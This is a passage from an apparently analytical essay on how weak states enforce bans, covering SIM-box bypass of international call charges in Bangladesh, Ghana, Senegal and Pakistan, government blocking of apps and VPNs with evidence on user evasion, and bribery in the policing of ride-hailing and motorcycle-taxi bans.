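Bangladesh has been fighting SIM boxes for almost two decades. In January 2007, a new military-backed interim government began a crackdown on illegal VoIP. At the time, only the state-owned telephone board could bring in foreign calls, according to The Financial Express' *Banglalink pays Tk 1.25b fine for illegal VoIP business* (2007). The Bangladesh Telecommunication Regulatory Commission (BTRC) found that licensed private phone companies were involved in the trade. It fined them a total of 6.15 billion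 taka, roughly $90 million at the time, according to the same newspaper's *Pvt telecom operators fined Tk 6.15b for illegal VoIP*.

The government then opened the business to private firms, but in a way that kept the price high. According to LIRNEasia, a think tank on communications policy in Asia, the 2007 licensing policy created three international gateways and three interconnection exchanges, and a call from abroad had to pass through one of each before it reached the recipient's phone company. Existing phone companies, internet providers and foreign investors could not bid for the licences to run them, which went mainly to the firms that offered the regulator the largest share of their revenue. The regulator also set the price of a call.

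The Financial Express' *Govt losing over Tk 12.08b yearly for illegal VoIP trade* included a prediction that illegal calls would fade away if the state's charge fell to 4 cents, close to the black-market price. By May 2009 the charge was 4 cents, yet the licensed gateways carried only 20 million of about 60 million minutes a day, according to BBN's *International incoming telephone call charge cut*. Illegal operators could lower their prices too, so the incentive to evade depended on the gap between the state's charge and the cost of a local call. The government cut the charge to 3 cents that month.

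A larger cut in September 2014, from 3 cents to 1.5, provides a better test. Legal traffic rose from 4.65 billion minutes in the eleven weeks before the cut to 7.46 billion in the ten weeks after it. But the regulator's income fell from $72.2 million to $44.8 million, as Customs Today reported in *Bangladesh faces $22m loss due cut in international incoming call termination rate* (2014). Traffic had to double to make up for the halved price, but it rose by only 60 percent. The government had also reduced the regulator's share of each call from 51.75 to 40 percent. At the old share, the regulator would have received about $58 million, so the price cut accounts for roughly half of its loss.

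The gateway companies soon put the charge back up, to 2 cents in August 2015, and legal traffic fell by 28 percent in the following months. The charge rose again in February 2018, to 2.5 cents. Legal traffic fell from 55 to 60 million minutes a day to about 32 million within ten months, according to The Financial Express' *Drastic fall in legal overseas incoming calls in last 3 years*. Calling apps were spreading at the same time, so the price rises can't account for the whole decline. Policing did not reverse the decline. The regulator blocked more than 100,000 SIM cards in a couple of months in 2018, but a senior official there told The Daily Star, in *Int'l incoming calls lowest in nine years*, that it was "running huge raids but the situation is not improving."

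The gateway companies had a reason to defend the high price. Insiders told The Financial Express that the gateways charged 2.5 cents a minute but shared revenue with the government and the other companies as if the price were 1.75 cents. In April 2017 the regulator had decided to lower the charge and make the gateways share all the revenue they received, but neither decision took effect.

### When the state's own company carries the illegal calls

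In June 2014 three private rivals of Teletalk, a small mobile operator owned by the Bangladeshi state, complained to the regulator, the BTRC. They cited the BTRC's own count for May of 38,613 suspicious Teletalk cards, against 8,280 for four other operators combined. In the first four days of June 2016 the regulator's detection tool identified 7,709 illegal calls, 99 percent of them from Teletalk cards. Teletalk had about 2 percent of the country's registered cards, according to Siddique (2016), in *Teletalk rules the roost*.

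Teletalk's managing director called the accusation a conspiracy by private operators and said the company was blocking 5,000 to 6,000 cards a day. The conspiracy claim is hard to believe because the readings came from the regulator's own tool. But the tool caught only a tiny sample of the 40 million or more illegal calls that the BTRC believed were arriving daily, so the true share may have been well below 99 percent.

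The BTRC blocked nearly 120,000 Teletalk cards in June 2015 and later fined the company 5 million taka, about $64,000, over 1,256 cards. In 2018 and 2019 it found 52,344 cards in illegal use across four operators. It set the fines at 266 million taka, then cut them in 2022 to 76.5 million, about $16 a card, after the companies promised to do better. Teletalk received the largest fine, 50 million taka, and planned to appeal again, according to NorvanReports' *Four Telcos sanctioned for SIMBox Fraud in Bangladesh, lessons for Ghana*.

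In July 2026 the BTRC fined the same four operators 86.8 million taka ($710,000), or 10,000 taka for each of 8,682 cards. Pham's *Bangladesh regulator fines operators over illegal VoIP SIM use* reports that 5,935 of the cards belonged to Robi, 1,882 to Banglalink, 681 to Teletalk and 184 to Grameenphone. The cards came from two raids, in Cumilla and Chattogram districts, so Teletalk's small share of them does not show that its national share has fallen. Banglalink said it had already deactivated most of its cards, and Grameenphone argued that the customers who misused the cards should be held responsible.

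Bangladeshi phone companies had little commercial reason to search for SIM boxes. Under the 2014 rules, the recipient's phone company received 22.5 percent of the 1.5-cent charge, about a third of a cent a minute. If the same call came from a SIM box with one of the company's own cards, the company received the full local price for every minute, so it earned more from the illegal call whenever that price was above a third of a cent. Nigeria's banks, by contrast, had little to gain from any one cryptocurrency trader.

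Teletalk is also harder to punish because the state owns it. A fine only moves money from one public account to another, and cancelling the licence would destroy a public company, so the threat that makes private intermediaries obey is much weaker. The regulator had noticed the calls and knew which network they came from, but it did not impose a penalty large enough to matter. That looks more like forbearance, the deliberate non-enforcement that Holland describes, than a lack of capacity.

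The figures do not show whether Teletalk's managers wanted the traffic or some employees were selling cards on the side. In Pakistan, operators told Dawn that illegal exchanges could not run without the connivance of phone company staff, because the lines they used were unusually busy late at night.

The regulator also seems to have been lenient with BTCL, the state company that runs one of Bangladesh's gateways. BTCL owes 11.06 billion taka, about $90 million, in revenue from incoming calls. The regulator capped its traffic in 2018, then lifted the cap in 2026 with the debt still unpaid, according to Hasan, in *Regulator lifts BTCL int’l call cap despite Tk 1,106cr dues*. The BTRC's chairman said BTCL's traffic had already fallen below the cap, which the traffic data confirm. But TIM Nurul Kabir, a telecoms expert, said private companies usually face stricter measures for similar breaches.

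### Surcharges in Ghana and Senegal

Fifteen African countries imposed a surcharge on incoming international calls in the five years to 2014. Each government set a minimum price that every operator had to charge and took part of it as tax. Most of the evidence on the effects comes from two studies by the consultancy Deloitte for the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. The operators opposed the surcharge and supplied the data, which Deloitte did not check.

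In June 2010 Ghana raised the price of incoming international calls from about 12 US cents a minute to 19. According to Deloitte's *Mobile taxation* (2011), one operator's incoming minutes fell by 35 percent in the first month and were 18 percent lower over six months than in the six months before. GSMA's *Surtaxes on International Incoming Traffic in Africa* (2014) cites another operator, which reported that calls through illegal SIM boxes rose by 279 percent between 2010 and 2013. Some of that increase may be due to better detection.

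In August 2010, Senegal introduced a surcharge that raised the price of calls from abroad to its mobiles from 14 euro cents to 21. It suspended the surcharge that November, restored it a year after first introducing it, and had dropped it again by 2014. One operator found growing numbers of SIM boxes even during the suspension. The operator told Deloitte that foreign phone companies had kept their retail prices high, so removing a surcharge may not immediately end the incentive for evasion.

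Ghana's communications minister, Haruna Iddrisu, estimated that the state was losing $5.8 million in taxes to illegal calls. Yet Modern Ghana reported that the government collected over $14 million in tax on international calls in six months. Deloitte's own figures also suggest that the surcharge raised money. In 2011, Deloitte estimated that the government was keeping about €3.4 million a month. Its 2014 study put the costs to Ghana and its African trading partners at about $29 million over more than three years, an amount the government could have recovered in under a year at the 2011 rate.

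That total leaves out what emigrants paid in higher call prices, which Deloitte put at $191 million across six countries. The surcharge was largely a transfer from emigrants to the treasury, and a finance ministry could reasonably want to keep it despite the illegal trade. But the gain may not last. The OECD's *International Traffic Termination* found that lost traffic may cancel out the expected increase in revenue.

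### Raids and prices in Pakistan

In October 2012 Pakistan routed all incoming international calls through one gateway, run by the telephone company PTCL, and fixed the price at 8.8 cents a minute. Each long-distance company received a set share of the revenue, so none had a reason to compete on price. ProPakistani reported that the minister for information technology, Anusha Rehman, later said legal traffic had halved within a month and illegal traffic had reached almost 1.4 billion minutes a month.

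Investigators carried out 188 raids in 2014–15, arrested 164 people and seized 706 gateways, according to Business Recorder's *Reasons behind grey trafficking decline spelled out* (2015). If each gateway carried as much traffic as the hypothetical Gambian box, carrying all the illegal traffic would have taken about 7,300 gateways. On that rough assumption, the authorities were seizing less than 1 percent of them a month.

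The government decided to abolish the arrangement in 2014, but several long-distance companies delayed this in court until the Supreme Court ruled against them in February 2015. Legal traffic, which a year of raids had failed to revive, then rose from about 450 million minutes a month to over 1.1 billion in June. This is the best evidence in any of these countries that removing a price gap does more than raids. Some of the increase probably came from people who could now afford to talk for longer, so illegal traffic may have fallen by less than legal traffic rose.

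Officials said Pakistan had lost 44.4 billion minutes of calls and 400 billion rupees in 13 months because of the arrangement. That would be 3.4 billion minutes a month, but legal traffic had been only 2 billion minutes a month before the arrangement began. The estimate also values each lost minute at about 9 rupees, the price that had driven callers away.

### A single operator, and systems that count calls

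Ethiopia had an easier task because the state company Ethio Telecom ran the only mobile network until 2022. It sold every SIM card and controlled the international gateway, so it could compare incoming international calls with activity on every card. It also lost the termination charge on each illegal call, whereas a private operator might gain from a call that cost the treasury money.

Ethiopia's Telecom Fraud Offences Proclamation of 2012 set prison terms of three to eight years for people who sold telephone calls over the internet, and up to two years for their customers. Ethio Telecom nevertheless continued to report losses to SIM boxes. Its monopoly made detection easier, but also let it maintain the price gap that made evasion profitable. It is hard to judge how well the ban worked because the company that enforced it also produced the traffic figures.

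Countries with several operators tried to get a similar view of the whole market by paying outside firms to monitor calls. Deloitte found in 2011 that four African governments were giving about half of their surcharge revenue to these firms. Ghana agreed a five-year contract worth $89 million in 2017, and Lesotho a seven-year one worth $36 million, according to another GSMA study, *Assessing the impact of telecoms traffic monitoring systems in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Okeleke, 2022).

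Tanzania reports the best result. Its regulator credits monitoring with cutting the illegal share of international calls from 70 percent in the early 2010s to 1 percent by 2018. Operators' improved fraud detection may also have contributed, as may callers' move to apps, which left less traffic for SIM boxes to carry. In the Republic of the Congo, which also had monitoring, incoming calls fell by 63 percent between 2016 and 2020, and revenue from the tax on them fell by 56 percent.

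A monitoring system can count calls and flag suspicious SIM cards, but someone still has to find the owner. Ghana's regulator broke up several operations that together held thousands of cards. According to NorvanReports, the regulator had not penalized any phone company by 2022, because sellers had been free to activate cards before anyone verified the buyer's identity.

### Cheaper calls and free ones

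The alternative to policing is to remove the price gap. Rohan Samarajiva of LIRNEasia had advised Bangladesh to bring the international charge closer to the domestic one, which he argued would also reduce the black money that causes corruption. Bangladesh eventually cut its minimum charge to 0.6 cents in February 2020 and 0.4 cents in January 2022 (Arif, *Govt cuts int'l call rate by $.002*, 2022). The 2026 raids show that some illegal trade survived. One possible reason is that gateway companies could charge more than the minimum, and a cartel controlled the market until April 2025 (The Daily Star, *BTRC dismantles IGW cartel*, 2025).

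A government can lower the charge with one order and needs no inspectors to enforce it. But it loses revenue, as Bangladesh found in 2014. The approach also suits only bans that exist to protect a price. If a government wants to stop all use of a technology, making the legal version cheaper will not help.

Apps such as WhatsApp and Viber removed much of the remaining demand for SIM boxes. A call between two app users travels entirely as internet data, so nobody owes a termination charge. Tanzania's incoming international calls fell by 14 percent a year between 2010 and 2020, or nearly 80 percent in all, while Kenya's fell by 2 percent a year. Okeleke attributes both declines largely to apps and the difference partly to Tanzania's higher prices.

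Once callers have switched to apps, a price cut may not bring them back. Pakistani officials estimated that about 500 million minutes a month had moved to apps while the price was high and might never return. Some governments responded by having network operators block the apps. In Bangladesh, illegal operators have begun to disguise commercial calls as app traffic, which the regulator finds much harder to detect than a SIM box, according to Naya Diganta's *ওটিটি অ্যাপের আড়ালে রাজস্ব ফাঁকির নতুন কৌশল* (2026).

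An OECD article quoted by LIRNEasia in *Why, when the solution is staring one in the face, do governments* (2015) pointed out that callers still pay the standard charge when the person they are phoning cannot afford an internet connection. These callers are therefore often emigrants with poor relatives.

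## Ordering network operators to block: bans on apps and VPNs

A government that wants to ban an online service such as WhatsApp or the chatbot Grok usually writes to the few licensed network operators and leaves them to carry out the ban, as Nigeria did with its banks. How well the operators can block the service, and how much lawful activity they disrupt, depend largely on the blocking method.

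### What a government can order

Every website has a name, such as example.org, and a numerical address that computers use to reach it. A phone looks up the address in a directory called the domain name system (DNS), usually through a server run by its network operator. In DNS blocking, the operator sets that server to return a false address or none at all. This requires no new equipment, and one engineer can add a name to the blocklist in minutes. It is the weakest method, however, because users can switch to DNS servers run by other companies. It also applies to a whole name, so an official who objects to one video has to block the entire site.

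With address blocking, the operator's routers discard anything sent to the service's numerical address. Operators already own routers, so most of the work is keeping the list of addresses current. Unrelated sites can share one address, and Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* that blocking it cuts off lawful sites too, which they call overblocking.

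Traffic inspection requires special equipment that reads part of each connection as it passes. Encryption hides what people do on a site, but the opening message of a connection usually shows the site's name. The equipment can cut or slow any connection that names a banned site or has the pattern of a VPN. It has to keep pace with all of an operator's traffic, and engineers have to update its rules as services change. Wendzel and colleagues explain that censors often run a quick check on all traffic and a slower one on suspicious traffic, because examining everything closely would take too many resources. Careless rules also disrupt sites that aren't banned. In March 2021 Russia's regulator slowed every site whose name contained "t.co", Twitter's link-shortening address, which also slowed microsoft.com and reddit.com.

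A government can also ask Apple and Google to remove an app from their stores. This requires no equipment, but both foreign companies have to agree. The service's website keeps working, and so do copies already on people's phones, at least until they need an update. Removing a VPN app also takes it away from people who use it to protect their work.

The bluntest order is a total shutdown, in which operators turn off equipment or withdraw the routing information needed to deliver data. Any operator can do this, but it also stops mobile money, on which much of Africa's informal trade depends. allAfrica's *Offline and Silenced* puts the cost of shutdowns in sub-Saharan Africa in 2024 at over $1.6 billion, though such totals are rough.

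Operators can also cut off more than the government wanted. On the morning of 18 November 2015, Bangladesh's regulator told internet providers to block Facebook, Facebook Messenger, WhatsApp and Viber. The whole country was offline by 1 p.m. and stayed offline for about an hour. *When the Internet Goes Down in Bangladesh* (Morshed, Dye and colleagues, 2017) reports that officials called the outage an accident.

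### How many operators, and who owns them

Each additional operator must receive the order, own the right equipment and submit to checks. Nepal's November 2023 block on TikTok took nearly a month to put in place because small providers were slower than large ones, according to Nepal News. Indian operators use different methods to block sites, and *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025) reports that only Jio inspected connections for site names. Customers of the other operators therefore faced a weaker block under the same law.

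An operator's ownership could affect whether it obeys a blocking order, because a government can replace the managers of a company it controls. A private owner may hesitate to comply, especially a foreign one that answers to courts and shareholders at home. Freyburg and Garbe (2018) tested this in *Blocking the Bottleneck*, using 33 national elections in sub-Saharan Africa from 2014 to 2016. They counted ten elections with a shutdown, meaning that the government cut or slowed internet access around the vote or blocked a major platform such as Facebook.

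For each election, the researchers recorded whether the state owned more than half of at least one internet provider, whether the country was an autocracy, and whether anyone outside the government committed election violence. They then looked for combinations of these conditions under which a shutdown always or never occurred.

| Conditions | Elections | Shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| State owns most of a provider, autocracy | 6 | 6 |
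| State owns most of a provider, democracy | 14 | 0 |
| State owns most of no provider, violent election | 4 | 4 |
| State owns most of no provider, little or no violence | 9 | 0 |

Together, the conditions correctly classify every case, but state control of a provider does not predict shutdowns on its own. Shutdowns accompanied 6 of the 20 elections where the state controlled a provider (30 percent) and 4 of the 13 where it did not (31 percent). Regime type explains most of the pattern, since nine of the ten shutdowns happened in autocracies. Autocracies that controlled a provider shut down the internet whether or not there was violence, while other autocracies did so only when there was violence. That difference rests on very few cases, such as the Central African Republic, which had no state-controlled provider, voted peacefully and stayed online.

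A perfect fit with three yes-or-no conditions is also easier to find among only 33 elections than in a larger sample. Blocking was so frequent in Ethiopia and Equatorial Guinea that Freyburg and Garbe could not be sure the election had prompted it.

Freyburg and Garbe describe how Uganda's government ordered network operators to block Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp on polling day in 2016. The government held a majority stake in none of the operators, but the large ones complied, including South Africa's MTN and India's Airtel. Vodafone Uganda, whose main owners were British and Dutch, stayed connected. Freyburg and Garbe suggest that companies from fast-growing economies are more willing to obey because they have expansion plans to protect, but one holdout among eight providers is weak evidence for that. The case does show that a government can get private firms to carry out most of a block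 just by controlling their licences.

### Turkmenistan and the single provider

In Turkmenistan the state has a monopoly on internet access, so officials don't need to persuade private operators to block sites. *Measuring and Evading Turkmenistan's Internet Censorship* (Nourin, Tran and colleagues, 2023) tested 15.5 million site names from outside the country and found that its filters blocked more than 122,000. The filters use DNS blocking and read site names in web traffic. Many of the rules are so broad that they would block another 5.4 million names with no connection to the apparent targets. Filtering is also uneven. A request for Twitter triggered the block at one internet address but not at the address next to it.

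A government willing to block millions of unrelated sites can enforce a ban with crude rules and few engineers. The network's small size also helps, with about 22,700 internet addresses for six million people.

Turkmenistan's filter is only part of the restriction. Access is slow and extremely expensive, and only 38 percent of the population is online. VPN users can face seven years in prison, and some citizens report having had to swear on the Quran not to install one. Still, Nourin and colleagues mention sudden increases since 2021 in the number of people trying to reach anonymity networks such as Tor, which hides who is visiting which site by passing traffic through several volunteers' computers. Turkmenistan restricts access largely by keeping most of its people off the internet, and a government that wants an online economy cannot copy that.

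Kyrgyzstan has tried to create a similar chokepoint while keeping its private providers. In July 2025 it nationalised a telecommunications company, ElKat, and ordered every provider to route international traffic through it from August. The decree gave ElKat this monopoly for one year, and the authorities proposed an extension when the year ended, according to Vesteinsson (2026) in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, the main essay of Freedom House's annual report *Freedom on the Net*.

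### Why a block that anyone can evade still works

Ukraine gives the best evidence on how ordinary users respond to a block they can bypass. In 2017 its government ordered internet providers to block VKontakte, a Russian social network, to curb Russian propaganda during the war with Russian-backed separatists. VPNs remained legal. Golovchenko's *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship* compared users in Crimea, where the ban did not apply, with users up to 50 kilometres north of the Crimean border, where it did. Activity in the two areas had followed a similar trend before the ban.

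At least 90 percent of users in the blocked area were still logging on a month or more later, most likely through VPNs, but they posted far less. The drop was as large among pro-Russian users as among pro-Ukrainian ones, so political conviction did not make people more persistent. Writing for The Journal of Politics blog (2021), Golovchenko attributes the drop to inconvenience, since a VPN added a few seconds to each login.

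*The Effects of Banning the Social Network VK in Ukraine* reports that posting fell by 60 percent after the ban, both for a typical user (from one post every four days to one every ten) and for a highly ideological user (from 4 posts a day to 1.6). This is only a before-and-after comparison. In ideological groups, the number of users fell by two-thirds but the level of activity did not change. The ban therefore removed much of the casual audience for propaganda but not its committed authors.

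A block suits a state with few police because it is certain to make every visit slightly harder, and nobody has to identify the visitor. By contrast, the shopkeeper in Becker's model weighs a large fine against a small chance of getting caught.

Golovchenko expects a ban to reduce use only if it really slows people down, they have a similar service to switch to, and the public already knows the banned service well. Ukrainians could move to Facebook. People can switch quickly. When Brazil blocked X in 2024, after the company declined to appoint a legal representative, more than 2.5 million users joined a rival, Bluesky, within days, according to Zhang and Sastry. X had about 21 million users in Brazil.

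Charging users works in much the same way as delaying them. In July 2018 Uganda began taxing people 200 shillings, about 5 US cents, for each day they used any of more than 50 social media apps. Phone companies collected the tax through mobile money. Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld (*Taxing dissent*, 2019) estimated the tax's effect with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other African countries whose Twitter use had tracked Uganda's before the tax. They counted users from tweets that carried a location.

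The tax reduced the number of Ugandans active on Twitter by 13 percent and the number of new accounts by 20 percent. The drop was about 17 percent among people without an Apple device, a rough sign of lower income, and 18 percent among those who tweeted less than once a day. Ugandans who used a VPN to avoid the tax could still tweet, so these figures already account for evasion. They cover a short period and one platform, whose users were probably better off than most Ugandans.

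Bangladesh's 2015 block lasted 22 days for Facebook and 26 days in all. Morshed and colleagues interviewed 21 people, too few to estimate how many Bangladeshis got around the block, but enough to show how some did and what stopped others. Only one knew how to disguise a connection before the block. Most of those who learned to use a VPN did so through friends or family, such as a 55-year-old man whose daughter installed one for him. A medical intern knew that her friends were using VPNs but could not find one that ran on her Windows phone. One man went back to ordinary calls to reach his son in Singapore, and his monthly bill passed 5,000 taka ($64) for the first time. The block therefore returned some of the revenue that phone companies had lost to calling apps.

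The police had no orders to search for VPNs, but some officers did so anyway. Constables stopped a student's rickshaw to check phones, found a VPN on another person's phone and kept the phone. The threat of losing a phone may deter people from using VPNs, but it also gives underpaid officers a new way to take property.

Social networks are especially vulnerable to small obstacles because each user depends on the others. A VPN is little use to a seller whose customers don't have one. A Bangladeshi who sold goods on Facebook gave up posting during the ban because orders had stopped. When Uganda blocked social media before its January 2021 election, sales almost stopped for Elizabeth Nagunda, a rice trader who took orders through Facebook and WhatsApp. She told The Star that even if she managed to run an advert, nobody would be there to view it (*Tech giants’ dreams of free Internet wither in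 African backlash*, 2021).

India's ban on TikTok went further because the company cooperated. In June 2020, after a deadly clash on the Chinese border, the government banned 59 Chinese apps. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their Indian stores, and TikTok stopped serving its roughly 200 million Indian users. Anyone who wanted to keep using it had to get past the company's own checks as well as the network's block. Users also had alternatives, since Instagram and YouTube both launched short-video features in India within three months. How many Indians kept using TikTok is uncertain, but its creators lost most of their audience at once.

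Suppliers are less able to help enforce a ban if they have to tell permitted users from forbidden ones. Australia made social media platforms bar children under 16 from December 2025, and the platforms had deleted about 5 million accounts by March 2026. Yet in one early survey that Vesteinsson cites, 85 percent of children under 16 said they were still using social media. TikTok only had to identify which users were in India, which is much easier than identifying which users are under 16.

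### When a block teaches people to use VPNs

A sudden block can also spread the tools for evading it. China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld note that the block led people to seek out other sensitive information. In one day, an app called VPN Express rose from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. In a sample of posts tagged with a location, the average number of people using Instagram from mainland China each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376, which was 53 percent of the earlier level.

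Those people could now also reach sites that China had blocked for years. New Twitter accounts from the mainland jumped by more than 600 percent that day. Most of the newcomers followed entertainers and athletes, but within a couple of days they were discussing Hong Kong politics about as often as established users.

This is compatible with the Ukrainian result. Nearly half of Instagram's Chinese users gave up, and the rest gained access to more than they had before. A government that wants to shrink one platform may accept that outcome, but one that wants to keep citizens away from political news may end up worse off. The gain in access should be greatest where a block comes without warning and people have no good substitute.

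People in other countries have also rushed to evasion tools after a block. Global Voices' *With messaging apps still banned, Bangladeshis turn to Tor and Twitter* (2015) reports that the number of Tor users in Bangladesh rose from about 2,000 to 12,000 within days of the country's 2015 block. About 28 percent of some 160 million Bangladeshis were online, so 12,000 was only about one internet user in 3,700. More people probably used VPNs, which are simpler.

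The VPN company Proton reported that sign-ups rose by over 8,000 percent during Nepal's ban of September 2025, according to TechRadar's *Nepal is the 8th country in 2025 to issue a social media* (2025), though that could still be a small number of people. Google's data show that YouTube traffic from Nepal fell from 6 to 9 September, although some of the missing traffic will have come from people whose VPNs made them appear to be abroad.

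The network operators that a government relies on to enforce a block can also lose money when their customers evade it. TikTok had kept copies of popular videos on servers inside Nepal, so internet providers did not have to fetch them over expensive international links. Nepal News reports that after the 2023 block, VPN users loaded the same videos from abroad, which raised the providers' costs.

### Banning the VPNs

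A government that bans an app has reason to ban VPNs too, but banks, software companies and call centres use them for ordinary security. Pakistan tried to separate lawful from unlawful use through registration. A company told the telecommunications regulator which internet address it would use a VPN from, and the regulator could then, in principle, block all unregistered VPNs. In November 2024 the interior ministry asked for such a block, with a deadline at the end of the month.

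The deadline passed without a general block, reportedly because the law ministry doubted that the government had the legal power to impose one. The scheme also suited Pakistan's many freelance programmers poorly, because they often work from home on connections whose IP address changes. The regulator turned to licensing VPN providers, which meant dealing with a few firms instead of many thousands of users. Pakistani ministers continued to post on X, which the government blocked from February 2024 to May 2025.

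Russia has far more equipment and legal power. Vesteinsson writes that in March 2026 the authorities reportedly told providers to bar VPN users. Soon afterwards, the research group RKS Global found that many mainstream Russian online services were checking visitors for signs of a VPN. Russia has also resorted to switching off mobile internet, including for 19 days in Moscow that March. It keeps a list of approved services, including state media and a state-owned messenger, that are supposed to work during these shutdowns, but in May 2026 people reported that they could not reach even those.

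Iran has gone furthest. It imposed a near-total shutdown for 20 days in January 2026, during mass protests, and another for about 88 days after the United States and Israel attacked in February. Most Iranians were offline for around 108 of the first 151 days of the year, part of that time under missile fire. In May providers began selling "Internet Pro", which gave access to the global internet at five times the normal price and required customers to accept surveillance. The government also raised the price of the VPNs it backs. In effect, it replaced a general right of access with an expensive permit so that officials and favoured businesses could keep working.

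Neither country found a way to stop evasion without disrupting other users' connections. A low-capacity state with a dozen private operators and little equipment for inspecting traffic is likely to have to choose sooner between tolerating evasion and disrupting those connections.

### Blocking to win concessions, and Nepal's collapse

Some governments block a service mainly to put pressure on the company. Nigeria suspended Twitter in June 2021, days after the company deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari. Mobile operators complied almost immediately. The attorney general threatened to prosecute people who kept tweeting, but many continued through VPNs and no wave of prosecutions followed. The government lifted the suspension in January 2022 and said Twitter had agreed to register a local company, appoint a representative and pay tax. It is hard to establish how far use fell because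 VPNs hide where users are. But if the aim was to make Twitter negotiate, the block did not have to keep everyone off the service.

Just before Uganda's January 2021 election, Facebook removed accounts that it linked to the information ministry, and the government blocked social media and then the whole internet. The government restored the other platforms within weeks but kept Facebook blocked for years, without winning any visible concession.

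Nepal's experience before September 2025 suggests that blocking platforms can pressure them to comply. Since November 2023 its rules had required social media companies to register with the communications ministry, and most ignored them. On 28 August 2025 the ministry gave them seven days to register. Internet Society's *Content blocking in Nepal, 3 September 2025* (2025) lists five platforms that had completed registration, including TikTok, and two that were still applying, including Telegram. Nepal had blocked TikTok until August 2024, and *Nepal blocked Telegram* (Xynou and Yachmeneva, 2025) documents that it had been blocking Telegram since July 2025. Both services that Nepal had recently blocked were therefore cooperating, while Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube and X were not.

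Nepal's government then ordered a block on 26 platforms. Measurements from inside the country confirmed that the most popular ones became hard to reach. Ukraine's ban on VKontakte had left people with close substitutes, but Nepal's block in one week removed most of the services its citizens used to talk to relatives, sell goods and follow the news.

On Monday 8 September, young people marched in Kathmandu against the ban and against corruption. Police killed 19 of them and injured more than 400 (Prasain, 2025, *Nepal lifts social media ban in wake of deadly crackdown*). The cabinet revoked the ban that night, and Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day. The block had lasted just over five days. The Record's *Nepal lifts social media ban after deadly youth protests* (2025) gave an early count of 29 dead, and the toll later passed 70.

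The ban triggered the unrest, but Chaturvedi (2025), in *Internet blocks rare in Nepal, not sole cause of Gen Z unrest*, points to unemployment, inflation and long-standing frustration with unstable governments. The police shootings probably did more than the ban to bring Oli down.

Some statistical evidence from Uganda's tax suggests that visible restrictions provoke protest. Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld estimated that protests and riots rose by 47 percent after the tax began, even as Twitter lost users. The increase was largest in the first 100 days. In the first ten days, more than 30 percent of tweets about protests and rallies mentioned a tax, compared with the usual less than 5 percent. They could not rule out other causes of the rise in protests.

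Nigeria's order to banks mostly affected people who traded cryptocurrency, and they each found out separately. A block on social media affects nearly everyone with a phone at about the same time, which gives people with different complaints a shared grievance. Nepal's communications minister, Prithvi Subba Gurung, said the government did not regret its ban and was lifting it only because protesters were using it as a pretext.

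## Policing vehicles on the street: ride-hailing and motorcycle taxi bans

Some governments have banned ride-hailing apps, which match passengers with drivers of private cars or motorcycles. Others have banned the motorcycle taxis that people hail on the street. Violations of both bans happen in public, but in thousands of places at once, and traffic officers at junctions usually have to stop them. No company can control the roads the way a network operator can slow a banned website for all its customers from one control room.

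### What happens at a stop

When a government bans paid rides in private cars, a car carrying two people still looks ordinary. An officer needs a reason to suspect it, such as a phone showing a map on the dashboard or a passenger sitting alone in the back. The officer then has to prove that the passenger booked the ride through an app. The driver can claim that the passenger is a cousin, and the passenger, who wants to get to work, will probably agree. The best evidence is on their phones, which the officer may have no right to search.

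Motorcycle taxis are easier to recognise than ride-hailing cars but harder to catch. Their riders wait at markets and call out to customers. In Lagos, Nigeria, riders go against the traffic to make chasing them dangerous, according to Sola Giwa, the state governor's transport adviser, whose remarks Onyema reported in the newspaper BusinessDay.

An officer who catches a driver breaking the ban can issue a fine, impound the vehicle, or take money and let the driver go. A fine has little effect unless the driver gives a real name and a court follows up. Impounding avoids both problems because the owner has to come forward to get the vehicle back. It also needs only a truck and a yard, which suits a state with weak courts. But it makes it easier for the officer to demand a bribe, because the driver badly wants the vehicle back.

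### How bribes weaken a penalty

*Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) provides the standard model of how an officer and a violator bargain over a bribe. Once the officer has caught the violator, any bribe above zero and below the fine leaves both better off than the fine would. The bribe is *λ* × *f*, where *f* is the fine and *λ*, between 0 and 1, is the officer's bargaining power. If the two bargain as equals over a $100 fine, the driver pays $50.

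Officers can also threaten to report drivers who have done nothing wrong, and those drivers will pay the same amount to avoid the same fine. This weakens the ban further, because obeying it no longer protects a driver from having to pay. Let *p* be the chance that a violator gets caught and *θ* the innocent driver's risk as a fraction of that. A person who cares only about average gains and losses breaks the rule if the gain is greater than

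(1 − *θ*) × *p* × *λ* × *f*.

In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the fine is $10,000 and the chance of getting caught is 11 percent. With honest officers, the law deters anyone who would gain less than $1,100 by breaking it. If officers take bribes worth 70 percent of the fine, that threshold falls to $770. If innocent people also face 30 percent of the risk that violators face, it falls to $539, less than half its original level.

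A higher fine still deters more people in this model, but it may raise the officers' income far more than it reduces violations. Suppose a thousand riders each gain between $0 and $50 a week from breaking a ban, with the gains spread evenly across that range. Officers catch 5 percent of violators each week and settle for half the fine. A $100 fine costs a rider an expected $2.50 a week, so 50 riders quit and the officers collect about $2,400 a week from the rest. If the government doubles the fine, another 50 riders quit and the officers collect $4,500. Their income rises by almost 90 percent, while the number of violators falls by about 5 percent. The officers' income would keep rising until the fine reached $1,000, when half the riders would have quit.

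The amount people pay in Lagos depends on what the collector can threaten. *The daredevils who keep Lagos moving*, a National Geographic article, quotes a rider who said people paid as much as 90,000 naira ($57) to recover a seized motorcycle. That is more than the 50,000-naira fine for riding on a banned route, which makes sense because the payment also gets the motorcycle back.

Riders on the Lagos-Badagry Expressway made much smaller payments, which were daily. In TheCable's *How ‘barrack boys’ levy road users flouting okada ban on Lagos highway*, riders described paying 200 to 1,000 naira to men who stopped them near an army barracks. The men were not police and had no power to issue fines. A rider and passenger who refused to pay usually had to get off and walk about 50 metres past the gate, though some riders reported beatings. Riders said soldiers backed the men, and the army did not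 respond to the allegation.

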